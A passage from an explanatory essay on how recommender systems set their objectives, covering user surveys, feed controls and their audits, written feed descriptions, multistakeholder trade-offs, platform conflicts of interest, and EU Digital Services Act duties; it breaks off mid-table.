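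Companies first tried to detect clickbait through simple signs in behaviour. Facebook checked how long people stayed on a page before coming back, and how many of those who clicked on a post also shared it. Later, Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers on headlines that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better than the hand-made measures alone. The method can also promote qualities that platforms want. Spotify has treated a playlist as fair if it includes artists at different levels of popularity, and Twitter tried to measure "healthy conversation" with models trained on human labels.

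Engineers can make the output of such a classifier an extra training target for the ranker or add it to the score when someone opens the app. They can also leave the ranker alone and use the classifier to decide which changes to launch. A company that launches only changes that reduce clickbait will end up with less of it, even if no term for clickbait appears in the score.

Stray and colleagues think the practice works but criticise it as reactive. Adding each value takes months or years of research and labelling, usually after the problem has become widespread, and designers work on the problems that they and their friends notice. Fixing one problem can also cause another. For example, ranking by time spent instead of clicks reduces clickbait but may encourage overuse. Labels also reflect the mistakes of the people who write them, and classifiers for toxic language have misclassified posts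 in ways biased by race and gender.

Language models have made the labelling stage cheaper. Participants in the 2024 workshop expected this, and the browser-extension experiment around that year's American election used classifiers for qualities such as compassion to re-rank feeds. But a cheaper classifier doesn't help a company decide whether its users need compassion from a feed, or whether more of it benefits them.

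Facebook tested whether its "meaningful social interactions" ranking change improved users' well-being, which was the purpose of the change. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that Facebook hadn't published any results for well-being, but internal documents quoted by Cunningham and colleagues report some. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and compared those who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, though a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations would probably have shown up if the groups were of equal size. The share of people who gave the highest rating for satisfaction with the platform rose by 0.5%.

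According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes often affect whether people report a specific experience, such as bullying or seeing nudity, but typically move broad measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A small average effect can hide larger effects on a few people, since an average change of 1% may be a change of 10% for one person in ten and none for the rest. Diet videos that most people can ignore, for example, might strongly affect someone with an eating disorder. YouTube's researchers have therefore worked on reducing unhealthy content for the 5% of users who see the most of it, rather than for the average user.

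### Ranking by what people endorse later

Most surveys ask for a reaction while the video is still on the screen. Stray and colleagues argue that people judge better when they are informed and have had time to think. They cite research in which many people said they watched more television than they approved of in retrospect. They suggest showing people a summary of their past month's recommendations and viewing, and asking how well it matches their goals. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) likewise treats regret among many users about their time on a platform as a warning sign.

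Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note labelled as rough, describes a recommender that would choose items people find engaging at the time and would still be glad to have seen weeks later. To identify these items, it would ask people to rate some of them after a few days and occasionally interview people in more depth. A model would then use their answers to interpret more plentiful data, such as clicks. The recommender would also learn when someone would rather be doing something else, so it could suggest a nap or a walk, options missing from the nurse's ranking of crime series and documentaries.

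Forethought considers a basic version feasible with present-day AI but hasn't tested one. It notes that people may not know what they want from a feed, or may misjudge afterwards what was useful. It adds that good predictions need a lot of data on long-term preferences, which people may not supply until the product is already good. Kuaishou gets answers for fewer than one view in ten thousand, even with an on-screen question that takes one tap. A question sent days after the view will probably get fewer answers.

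Surveying users a week later is harder because they forget most of what they saw. Someone who scrolls through 200 posts on Tuesday won't remember most of them by Sunday, so the company has to show each post again or ask only about the ones they remember. Showing a post again partly measures a new reaction to it. Asking only about remembered posts leaves out most of the feed, including pleasant posts that people enjoy and forget, and a ranker trained on the answers would learn to favour memorable posts. The delay also lets people judge a post by how things turned out. If a storm changes course, a warning about it looks like a waste of time by the weekend, even though it was right to show it at the time.

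A monthly summary avoids asking about forgotten posts, but one overall rating doesn't show which of several thousand items to change. Forethought's proposal to combine a few deep interviews with plentiful behavioural data is meant to address this, and it resembles what Milli, Belli and Hardt did with a single button. It would work only if people's clicks predict well enough what they later say in interviews, and nobody has yet published a test of that on a live feed.

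## Letting users say what the recommender should aim at

When a company surveys its users, it chooses the question and who gets asked. User controls let people take more of the initiative. Cunningham and colleagues define a user control as a setting that directly changes what a person's own feed shows, such as following an account, blocking a topic or switching to a chronological feed. They exclude likes, which other people can see and which affect the feed less directly.

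### From a button to the score

User controls act at different points in the ranking. Following an account adds its posts to the pool of candidates, while blocking one removes its posts with a filter. "Not interested" can have several effects. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, Instagram removes posts by that author and then tries to demote similar posts.

How far pressing "not interested" demotes similar posts depends on how much it raises the predicted chance that the person will press it again. In August 2026, X's weights were 0.5 for a like and −43.2 for "not interested". Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that someone will like a betting post and a 0.1% chance that they will press "not interested". These terms add up to 0.050 − 0.043, or 0.007. If the person presses the button on a few betting posts and the predicted chance of a press on the next one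 rises to 0.3%, the total drops to 0.050 − 0.130, or −0.080. The weight stays the same, and the person can't tell how many presses it takes to move the prediction that far.

Each press is also training data for other people's feeds. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It still used light negative feedback, such as closing a post, to train a model that predicts dislikes. When it added that model to the ranking, "worth your time" answers rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. A rarely used button can therefore improve the feeds of people who have never noticed it. Some people abuse these controls by reporting or hiding posts to help a cause, and some platforms limit how much such signals count.

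### Whether the buttons work

The largest independent test of YouTube's buttons used data from 22,722 volunteers, according to *Does This Button Work?*, a report by Mozilla, the non-profit foundation behind the Firefox browser. In the experiment, described in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. When volunteers pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals or, in a control group, nothing. Mozilla assigned volunteers to these groups at random. Research assistants then judged whether some of the later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos, and a model trained on their judgements classified the rest.

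In the control group, about 2.3% of later recommendations were too similar to videos users had rejected. The most effective button prevented 43% of these, which would lower the rate to about 1.3%. Mozilla called this inadequate. Both rates are low, but someone who has rejected war footage may not want to see even one more such video a day.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used simulated users instead. Each watched 40 videos on one subject, such as antitheism or right-wing politics, and then used a single method 40 times to try to get rid of that subject. The table shows the paper's results beside Mozilla's, which come from Engadget's report.

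| Button | Similar recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the subject's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two audits disagree most about "not interested". Repetition could explain some of this, because if each press removed 11% of what was left, 18 presses would remove 88%. But by the same reasoning, 40 attempts with "Don't recommend channel" should have removed nearly everything, and they removed only half, mostly because YouTube kept recommending videos on the same subject from other channels. The simulated users also only pressed the button, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube and may have watched the kind of video they had rejected. Liu and colleagues had only five simulated users for each combination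 of subject and method. They found no significant effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video, where Mozilla also found the buttons less effective.

A later audit of TikTok separates the effect of pressing "not interested" from the effect of what the person watches. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied one account's viewing history into several new accounts, which then differed only in what they did next. In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "not interested", which is about what a new account would see. In 15 longer runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, pressing the button worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five.

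The researchers then had some accounts start watching the subject again. The subject came back in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped it, meaning they saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. It came back in five runs for accounts that had pressed the button. Someone who has started to enjoy cooking would welcome the subject's return, but someone trying to give up betting who watches one clip in a weak moment would not. The app can't tell these users apart unless they can say "don't show me this even if I watch it".

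Kaplan and colleagues caution that real people have more than one interest and are less persistent than the accounts in their audit. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of this kind and reported that their findings were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time.

### Topic lists and a choice of feeds

"Not interested" is useful only after something unwanted has appeared. A topic setting lets people act beforehand. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics that Instagram thinks they like and lets them type in topics they want more or less of. It started with Reels, Instagram's short videos, and has since spread to the Explore page and the main feed. The simplest way to build such a setting would be to add a term to the score,

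b × P(item s is about the topic)

where b is positive for "more" and negative for "less". The person supplies the topic and the sign, and the company still chooses the size of b. It also chooses which requests to allow. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* points out that nobody can ask for fewer adverts.

People who choose a different feed replace the whole utility function. The new feed may be one the platform offers, such as a chronological feed, or one made by an outsider. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone write a ranking that other people can subscribe to. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that tens of thousands of these custom feeds exist and that some have tens of thousands of users.

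An outside provider doesn't need to maximise the platform's revenue, but it can rank only with data that the platform shares. If this data doesn't include what people linger on, the provider can't accurately predict what will hold their attention, which some users would see as an advantage. Providers can also chase subscribers in the same way that platforms chase daily users, and subscribers have little more to judge a provider by than a description and a few days' experience.

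Few people switch away from a platform's default. In 2022, between 1 and 10% of Twitter's users opted out of the ranked feed. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn that setting on, but 35% kept them hidden when it was the default. So low use of an optional setting is poor evidence that people prefer the default, and high use of the same setting when it is on by default would be nearly as poor evidence that they prefer it.

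### Describing a feed in words

Language models have made it possible for users to write requests to a recommender in ordinary sentences. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced in February that users of Threads, its text-based social network, could write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and say what they wanted to see more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, and other people can apply it to their own feeds by reposting it. The three-day limit suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series better than someone with a lasting preference, and having to post publicly is awkward for private requests, such as seeing fewer videos about dieting. Meta gave no figures on how many people use the feature or how much it changes what they see.

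The best independent evidence comes from Popowski and colleagues, who tested feeds built from written descriptions with 400 Americans. Each participant first described a feed they would like. Half then produced a second description by answering a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, which subjects belonged in it and what kind of posts they liked. The other half wrote a second description themselves, with written advice to consider the same things. For each description, a language model filtered at least 10,000 Bluesky posts for relevance and ranked the remaining posts by how well they matched it. Participants then compared their two feeds.

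| Second description came from | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

After an interview, people liked 56% of the posts in the new feed, compared with 50% in the old one, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. The researchers think people know roughly what they want but don't foresee the decisions involved. For example, one participant asked for news of "my community", and the interviewer had to ask where that was.

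The interviews could also do harm. Some people ended up with descriptions so detailed that few posts fitted them, and their feeds became repetitive or filled up with irrelevant material. One person asked for *Star Wars* in both descriptions but got more of it from the first. The interview also seems to have made people pickier, since those who had one rated even their original feed lower than the other group did.

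Both feeds in every comparison came from a written description, so the experiment shows that a good description beats a hasty one, but not that either beats an ordinary engagement ranking. People also judged the feeds once, immediately after making them, so nobody knows whether they would have kept using them.

A company could instead let people pick from a list of qualities. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a system that uses language models to let people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. People then don't have to write out what they want, but they still have to decide how to weigh wisdom against usefulness.

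A language model can help users set a recommender's aims without ranking the posts itself. In *PILOT* (2025), the model translates a user's request into proposed filters and weights, which take effect only if the user accepts them. It also labels posts by topic but never scores them. Users can therefore read, correct and delete the specification, whereas a model that rates each post against a paragraph of text may weigh the same sentence differently from one post to the next.

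### One request worked through

Suppose someone writes "fewer arguments, more about gardening, but keep local news". A model could translate the first two wishes into terms added to the existing score:

new score = old score + 0.3 × P(gardening) − 0.3 × P(argument)

"Keep local news" is harder to handle because the user wants something not to change. The table shows four invented posts. The last three columns give each post's new score under the formula, its score with the weight on arguments doubled, and its score with local news exempt from the original penalty.

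| Post | Old score | P(gardening) | P(argument) | As written | Double penalty | Local news exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips on pruning roses | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Local row over closing the allotments | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Local road closures | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Celebrity feud | 0.35 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.08 |

The pruning tips rise and the celebrity feud falls to the bottom in every version, so the request clearly gives the system some guidance. But the row over the allotments comes first, second or third, because it is an argument, a gardening story and local news, and the user didn't say which of these matters most.

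Some of the remaining ambiguities are about what the user's words mean. "Arguments" might cover only insults, any disagreement, or a polite post with a furious discussion underneath. "Gardening" may or may not include adverts for lawnmowers. The system could settle these by asking the user a question or showing examples, and could also ask which town counts as local.

The other ambiguities are about quantity. If "keep" means that two posts in every twenty must be local news, the rule depends on the whole feed, so it can't be a score for a single item. The system would also have to find two local stories on a day when nothing has happened. If "keep" means only that local news shouldn't lose places to gardening, some other subject has to make room, and the person hasn't said which. They also haven't said how much gardening is enough or whether the request should lapse in November. A person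 could accept a proposed weight of 0.3 without knowing what it does. It would be more useful to show them the feed before and after, and let them move the allotments post to where they think it belongs.

### Groups that set the objective together

These controls let people adjust their own feeds within limits the company has set. People could also help decide the objective for everyone, which matters when one person's recommendation affects somebody else. Stray and colleagues describe a volunteer service that delivered donated food. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their views on trade-offs such as efficiency against fairness, and the service then used the models to cast votes on its decisions.

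The service used a Borda count, which gives each option points based on its place in a voter's ranking. Suppose, to simplify, that each group has one vote and that a delivery could go to the nearest charity, the neediest one, or one in between. An option earns two points for each first place and one point for each second place.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nearest | In between | Neediest |
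| Donors | Nearest | In between | Neediest |
| Recipients | Neediest | In between | Nearest |
| Staff | In between | Neediest | Nearest |

The charity in between wins with five points, against four for the nearest and three for the neediest, although the nearest is ranked first most often. If the drivers had two votes because there are more of them, the nearest charity and the one in between would tie at six points, so whoever allots the votes decides part of the specification.

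The designers of the food service reported that the new algorithm distributed food better and that people thought it was fairer. The approach would be harder to copy on a social network, because the food service had four recognisable groups and one kind of decision, while a feed affects viewers, creators, advertisers and people who don't use it. Stray and colleagues found that companies had rarely involved users in setting objectives.

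### Whether people will do the work

On most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any ranking control other than following, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Some of this low use may come from people not knowing the controls exist, which makes it a weaker objection to relying on them. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know that YouTube's "not interested" button existed. Among those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. TikTok puts its "not interested" button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press.

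People use controls more when they are easier to use. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold with prompts and more visible buttons. Volunteers who saw Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per thousand videos, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own menus. That difference wasn't statistically significant because people varied so much, but it became significant when Mozilla excluded those who gave the most feedback. Even a tenfold rise from 1% would leave 90% of people with the default, so a company that offers controls still needs to choose a good default.

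Some participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report on hoped that written requests might attract people who dislike menus, but others doubted that people who won't press a button will write a sentence. In the feed experiment, the interview took longer than writing a description, but people found it no more demanding and slightly less frustrating. They were paid $11 for about 40 minutes, however, and ordinary users may be less patient. The formal work on steering also suggests that even well-informed users need a good deal of foresight for the effort to be worthwhile. If users could copy a friend's settings or subscribe to a stranger's feed, they wouldn't each have to do all the work themselves.

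Asking users to specify what the recommender should aim at can also shift blame onto them. If users can type "less outrage" into a box, a company can tell anyone who complains about outrage that they should have typed it, even though the company wrote the utility function used for everyone who doesn't.

People may also ask for the wrong thing. The nurse might type "documentaries" only because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches them. That is a good reason to make instructions easy to change and to ask her later how they turned out, but not to ignore them. What she watches at eleven at night is at least as fallible a guide, and she can't correct it by rewriting a sentence.

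### Overriding people for their own good

If neither people's choices nor their instructions are reliable, a company might decide for itself what is good for them. The usual objection to this paternalism is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even if they do so badly. A practical objection is that a company that can barely predict whether someone will call a post worth their time can't know whether that person should go to bed. The platform that promoted celebrities' bedtime messages meant well, but late-night viewing went up.

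Defenders of intervention can reply that a recommender can't leave people alone, since it has to put something first. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It’s Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, add that companies work to shape the preferences they claim to serve. If someone watched episode four because of autoplay, switching autoplay off hardly overrides their wishes. But advertising, friends and upbringing shape every preference, so if such influence alone were enough to justify overriding a choice, any choice could be overridden.

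It matters a lot who asked for the restriction. Suppose the nurse tells the app on Sunday not to offer her crime series after eleven on work nights, but after eleven on Tuesday she wants episode four. If the app refuses, it is enforcing her own rule, which is quite different from a company imposing one on every nurse. The experiment with self-imposed screen-time limits showed that people want this kind of help. She may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as a day off on Wednesday. The app could let her cancel the rule at any time but make the change take effect the next morning, which respects a real change of mind and gives an impulse time to pass.

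The decision is harder for children, or for adults with a gambling problem who haven't asked for any restriction. Without the kind of consent the nurse gave, the case for intervening rests on the size of the harm. A company could at least start with the mildest step, such as not recommending betting videos but still letting people search for them.

### Judging a feed by what people are able to do

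Sgarro and Ramachandran would stop judging platforms by either engagement or satisfaction. They object to engagement for much the same reasons as other critics of revealed preference, and to satisfaction ratings because people adapt to their circumstances. Someone with poor eyesight or a bad internet connection may have learned to expect little and give a service the same rating as someone who gets far more from it. People can also answer a quick question about satisfaction without reflecting.

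Their alternative is economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which evaluates people's lives by what they are able to do and be, and have reason to value. Two people might each watch three crime episodes and rate the evening four out of five. One could easily have found a documentary, messaged a friend or told the app to stop at eleven. The other has an app that offers only crime shows and hides its settings. Their logs and survey answers are identical, but on Sen's approach the second person is worse off because they had fewer options.

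This is a reason to care about controls that few people use, since an option can be valuable even to someone who leaves it alone. It also sets a higher standard than a list of features, because a button that 44% of people have never heard of isn't a real option for them, and neither is one that stops working after a single lapse. Audits like those of YouTube and TikTok measure how far a person who wants a different feed can get one, which is close to this standard.

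Capabilities are hard to turn into a ranking score, however. More thumbnails on the screen would mean more options, but also more temptation. Somebody has to decide which options matter, and Sgarro and Ramachandran want people to do this by examining and publicly debating their values. They don't say how a company should weigh the results, or what it should do if people still disagree. Their approach also leaves some room for paternalism, because a person's "scrutinised" values can become whatever the people doing the scrutiny think they should be. The nurse is best protected against that if she scrutinises her own values and can then change the settings.

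## Whose goals the function serves, and how outsiders can check

The nurse can change only the settings the company gives her, and the company designs them with goals of its own. In economics, a *principal* is someone on whose behalf another person acts, such as a family selling its house through an estate agent. Stray and colleagues take the word from AI research, where the alignment problem is how to make a system's behaviour fit its principal's values. They want recommendations to fit the goals of users, designers and society, so a recommender has several principals, who may want different things.

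A recommender can therefore be aligned with its owner but not with its users. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, point out that if users leave a platform after meeting their perfect match, perfect matches become less valuable to the platform. Suppose a dating app charges €20 a month, and a typical user would stay for another ten months unless she finds a partner. Introducing her to someone with a 30% chance of becoming her partner costs the owner €60 in expected fees, and introducing her to someone with a 5% chance costs €10. A recommender that maximises her fees will choose the second person, even though meeting the first would be better for her.

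The owner's and users' interests may be closer than this suggests. If each person who finds a partner tells friends about the app, and those friends together pay €250, the owner earns €50 overall from each success. Maximising revenue then favours the first person. An owner who looks only at this year's fees might never discover this.

### Three explanations for a gap

When a utility function serves users badly, there are three likely explanations:

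- *A mistake in specification:* the designers wrote a function that doesn't express their own goal.
- *A limit of measurement:* they know what they want but have no good way to compute it.
- *A conflict of interest:* the function suits the owner, whose goal differs from the users'.

Outsiders can't tell from the feed alone which explanation is right, since even a well-meaning platform can fail its users. They can tell more from how the company responds when it learns of the problem. Designers who made a mistake should be surprised by it and correct it, even if the correction earns them nothing. If the problem is poor measurement, the gap between the function and users' interests should shrink when a better measure becomes available, and a charity with the same data should have a similar gap. A company with a conflict of interest will reject changes that it knows would help users, because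 they cost too much.

A simple model makes this test more exact. Let Δu be a change's benefit to users, by a measure the company trusts, and Δr its effect on long-run revenue. The company adopts the change if

Δr + λ × Δu > 0

where λ is the revenue it will give up for one unit of benefit to users. Suppose it adopts a change that costs €1 million and brings users 4 units. Then λ must be more than 0.25 million. If it rejects one that costs €6 million and brings 3 units, λ must be less than 2 million. A change that earns €1 million and also helps users reveals nothing, because even a company with a λ of zero would adopt it.

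Most of the improvements that companies publicise are of that last kind, including Meta's and Kuaishou's use of surveys. Companies rarely publish the informative decisions, in which users gained and revenue fell.

Even these decisions can be misread. A company may accept a short-term loss because it expects more revenue later, as YouTube might have done when it demoted tabloid-style videos. It may also reject a change because it doubts the survey evidence that users would benefit. To work out the motive, outsiders need to know what the decision-makers believed at the time, which usually means reading the company's internal documents.

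### Applying the test to TikTok's use of viewing time

In November 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, criticised TikTok on the preliminary view that it gives more weight to how long people watch than to their express choices to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. As a result, pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed.

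Measurement limits don't explain this well. TikTok already records the button presses, and a press shows what a user wants more directly than thirty seconds of watching does. A press is still somewhat ambiguous, since someone may dislike one video about dieting and welcome others. That is a reason to ask a follow-up question, but it hardly justifies trusting viewing time more.

An unnoticed mistake is also unlikely, because TikTok had introduced measures to diversify the feed and so knew that repetition could be a problem. Its staff may have mistakenly believed that those measures worked.

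A conflict of interest would easily explain the choice, because longer viewing benefits an app that sells advertising. Confirming this would require knowing whether TikTok had tested a heavier weight on the button, whether users were better off, and what the change cost. The published accounts of the finding describe no such test. TikTok disputes the finding, and Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes the company as saying that the Commission's claims are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see. The audit by Kaplan and colleagues gives each side some support, since the button worked but its effect didn't always last once viewing of the subject resumed.

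It is reasonable to suspect a conflict of interest, but the evidence doesn't yet show one. If TikTok now gives the button more weight, that won't settle the matter, because even an owner who cared nothing for users might make the change to avoid a possible fine.

### A term for each party

Researchers who study *multistakeholder* recommendation try to include everyone's interests explicitly. Milano and colleagues distinguish four groups: users, the providers of the items, the platform, and society. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) divide these groups more finely in *De-centering the (Traditional) user*. On a music service, songwriters may earn royalties when people play someone else's recording, and a concert hall may sell more tickets when the service recommends a band. When a recommender suggests children's books to teachers, the children assigned the books never see the recommendations.

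A score with terms for the user, the creator and the owner might look like this:

score(c, s) = α × U(c, s) + β × K(s) + γ × O(c, s)

U is the benefit to the user, K is the benefit to the item's creator, and O is the benefit to the owner. Here are three invented tracks that compete for one place in a playlist.

| Track | User | Creator | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song by a famous band | 8 | 2 | 3 |
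| Song by a new folk singer | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Cheap background music | 5 | 1 | 9 |

The folk singer gains most from a play because she has few listeners, and the owner gains most from background music because it pays less for those tracks. The next table shows which track ranks first under different weights. Each party's loss is the difference between its result and the best result it could have had.

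| Weights on user, creator, owner | Winner | User's loss | Creator's loss | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Famous band | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Folk singer | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 1, 0, 1 | Background music | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Somebody loses in every row. Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on the units. If the company measured its own benefit in units half as large, the owner's column would read 6, 4 and 18, and background music would win with equal weights too. Milano and colleagues regard this as a central difficulty, because nobody has a common measure for a listener's enjoyment, a singer's career and a company's profit. They also argue that designing a recommender only around users doesn't avoid the difficulty. Online shops often favour less popular products to sell more of their catalogue, and in a purely user-centred design the shop's interest enters as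 an unexplained bias.

A company can protect users without setting every exchange rate between their benefit and its own. It could exclude any track that reduces the user's benefit by more than 2 points, then choose among the rest by its own benefit. It would choose the famous band, whatever the units in the owner's column. But someone still has to choose the 2-point limit and measure the user's benefit well enough to enforce it.

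How a company pays creators also affects who loses. Milano and colleagues describe Spotify's system, which pools subscription money and divides it among artists by their share of all plays. Suppose two subscribers pay €10 each, and the service passes all of it on to artists. One plays 90 pop tracks and the other plays 10 folk tracks. The pop artists get €18 and the folk artists €2, although the folk fan paid half the money. A recommender that keeps the pop fan listening longer would shift even more of the money to pop artists, even if the folk fan's listening stayed the same.

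Milano and colleagues also suggest that Spotify benefits when listeners stick to predictable tastes, because advertisers can target them more easily. They infer this from the business model and don't measure whether the recommendations narrow anyone's taste. There is firmer evidence that Spotify's own interests affect its recommendations. Burke and colleagues found a statement near the bottom of Spotify's page on recommendations that "commercial considerations, such as the cost of content" may influence what it recommends in some cases. This can't be an accident, and Spotify can hardly have trouble measuring its own costs, so it is an openly disclosed case of the owner's interest affecting recommendations. The statement doesn't give the size of the effect, so listeners may lose very little.

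Burke and colleagues say such openness is rare, and that labels like "Recommended for you" encourage people to think only the user counts. They want researchers to measure results separately for each group, even when a company doesn't plan to add those measures to its ranking. The standard research datasets contain little or nothing about anyone except the user, so outsiders usually can't measure results for creators and owners.

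### Whether competition would help

If users could move easily between recommenders, an owner who served them badly might lose them. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) tests this idea in a simulated society. Each person is a node in a network and either cooperates or defects with neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. People sometimes copy a neighbour who is doing better. They also try to drop neighbours who defect, and a recommender suggests replacements.

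Carvalho counts each replacement as engagement and measures social good by the final share of cooperators. In this society, engagement tends to depend on dissatisfaction, because someone surrounded by cooperators has no reason to ask for new neighbours. Carvalho first trained recommenders for each goal on small networks. Those trained to maximise engagement generally left few cooperators, though in networks of 30 people the best of them left about half.

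For the competition, Carvalho used networks of 1,000 people who could switch recommender by copying a better-off neighbour. The "aligned" recommender suggested random cooperators, and the "engagement" one suggested random people. A third option, the "local rule", used no central recommender and picked a neighbour of the person being dropped. The results are averages over 30 runs.

| Recommenders at the start | Final share of cooperators |
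|---|---|
| Local rule only | 0% |
| Engagement only | 6% |
| 90% local rule, 10% engagement | 0% |
| 90% local rule, 10% aligned | 36% |
| 90% local rule, 10% a mix of others | 43% |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned | 47% |
| Aligned only | 52% |

Carvalho concludes that competition generally makes this society better off. That holds when the alternative is a bad recommender or none. In the run that began with 90% of people using the engagement recommender, the aligned one spread to more than half of the population. But an aligned recommender alone did better than any mixture, so the gain came from people being able to adopt a good option. Competition brought no gain when the only newcomer was the engagement recommender.

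The simulation leaves out most of what makes switching hard in reality. Its users can see who is doing better, and they can change recommender without losing their friends or their history. The competition also used simple fixed rules, because training recommenders on 1,000 people took too much computing power. The rule representing engagement was not good at engagement, since mixing it with the aligned recommender produced nearly six times as many replacements as using it alone. Carvalho suspects that a recommender trained under competition might serve people well until most of them had joined and then begin to exploit them, but didn't test this.

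### A present-day alignment problem

Some people who worry about future AI see recommenders as an early version of the same problem. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, make this case to effective altruists, who try to work out where effort and money do the most good. They argue that thousands of engineers are using advanced machine learning to increase clicks, time spent and other measures that are only weakly related to what users care about.

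Vendrov and Nixon mainly argue that learning to align recommenders with people's values could help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Both problems require learning what people value from scarce feedback and ordinary language, and building systems that hold up when people try to manipulate them, as advertisers and governments already do with feeds. Because recommenders have billions of users, researchers could find out quickly whether an idea works. Vendrov and Nixon guess that solving the problem for recommenders might solve 1 to 10% of it for AGI.

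Vendrov and Nixon also estimate the direct harm. People spent roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on the largest services, equivalent to 100 million people using them around the clock. If better recommenders made that time 1% better, users would gain the equivalent of a million years of healthy life every year. They say the true figure could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller.

The 1% is an assumption, and a reader objected that the article gave little evidence of any harm. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note, rightly conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", though they said their main argument didn't depend on it. The later experiments that changed people's feeds don't support the estimate either, since they found no detectable effect on well-being.

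The concession matters less to someone who studies recommenders to learn about AGI, who doesn't need them to be harmful now, than to someone who wants to improve people's lives. Without a specific problem to solve, it is hard to know whether a change will help or hurt. Ranking by what people endorse on reflection, for instance, could go wrong in two ways. A model with few such judgements could misjudge unfamiliar items, and people who judge harshly how they spent their evenings might remove a lot of harmless fun. Other changes, such as letting researchers study the systems, carry less of this risk.

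Vendrov and Nixon think the market hasn't solved the problem because the research is difficult and companies underinvest in work whose benefits others would share. They expect companies to adopt aligned recommenders quickly once someone shows that these are practical and profitable. Of the three explanations, they mostly favor measurement. If conflict of interest is the larger cause, better research will produce methods that companies use only when doing so is profitable. As Vendrov and Nixon acknowledge, companies may also use the same methods to increase anger rather than reduce it.

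### What outsiders can see

Published code can show what a function rewards. X's release of its weights, for example, showed how many points a predicted reply earns. But outsiders can't confirm that the published program is the one that runs, and the code doesn't include the tests a change must pass before launch. A company could publish every weight without disclosing that it rejects any change that lowers viewing time.

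Data access helps outsiders learn what people saw and did. Public posts alone are of limited use because they don't show who saw them. Researchers need records of individual feeds, ideally with survey answers from the people who used them. They could then measure the gap as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter, but without recruiting everyone through a browser extension.

Auditors using volunteers or test accounts can establish that a button does little or that a feed favours certain posts without the company's cooperation. Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University judged 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either broken or too hard to find, according to *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026). They also complained that teenagers can easily dismiss Instagram's reminders about time spent. Meta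 replied that the reminders were working as intended and that young people should ultimately decide for themselves, though parents could set strict limits. Meta's reply implies that the reminders are weak on purpose, but it leaves open whether the company was respecting teenagers' choices or protecting its viewing figures.

None of these methods reveals what a company knew when it made a decision. To learn that, outsiders need records of the company's experiments and discussions. These records have mostly come from leaks, though regulators and courts can demand them.

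### What European law requires

Four articles of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) directly concern recommenders. "Very large" platforms are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Explain in plain language, in the terms and conditions, the main parameters of the recommender, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. If there are several options, let users switch easily. |
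| 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to minors, elections, and physical and mental well-being, and consider how the recommender contributes. |
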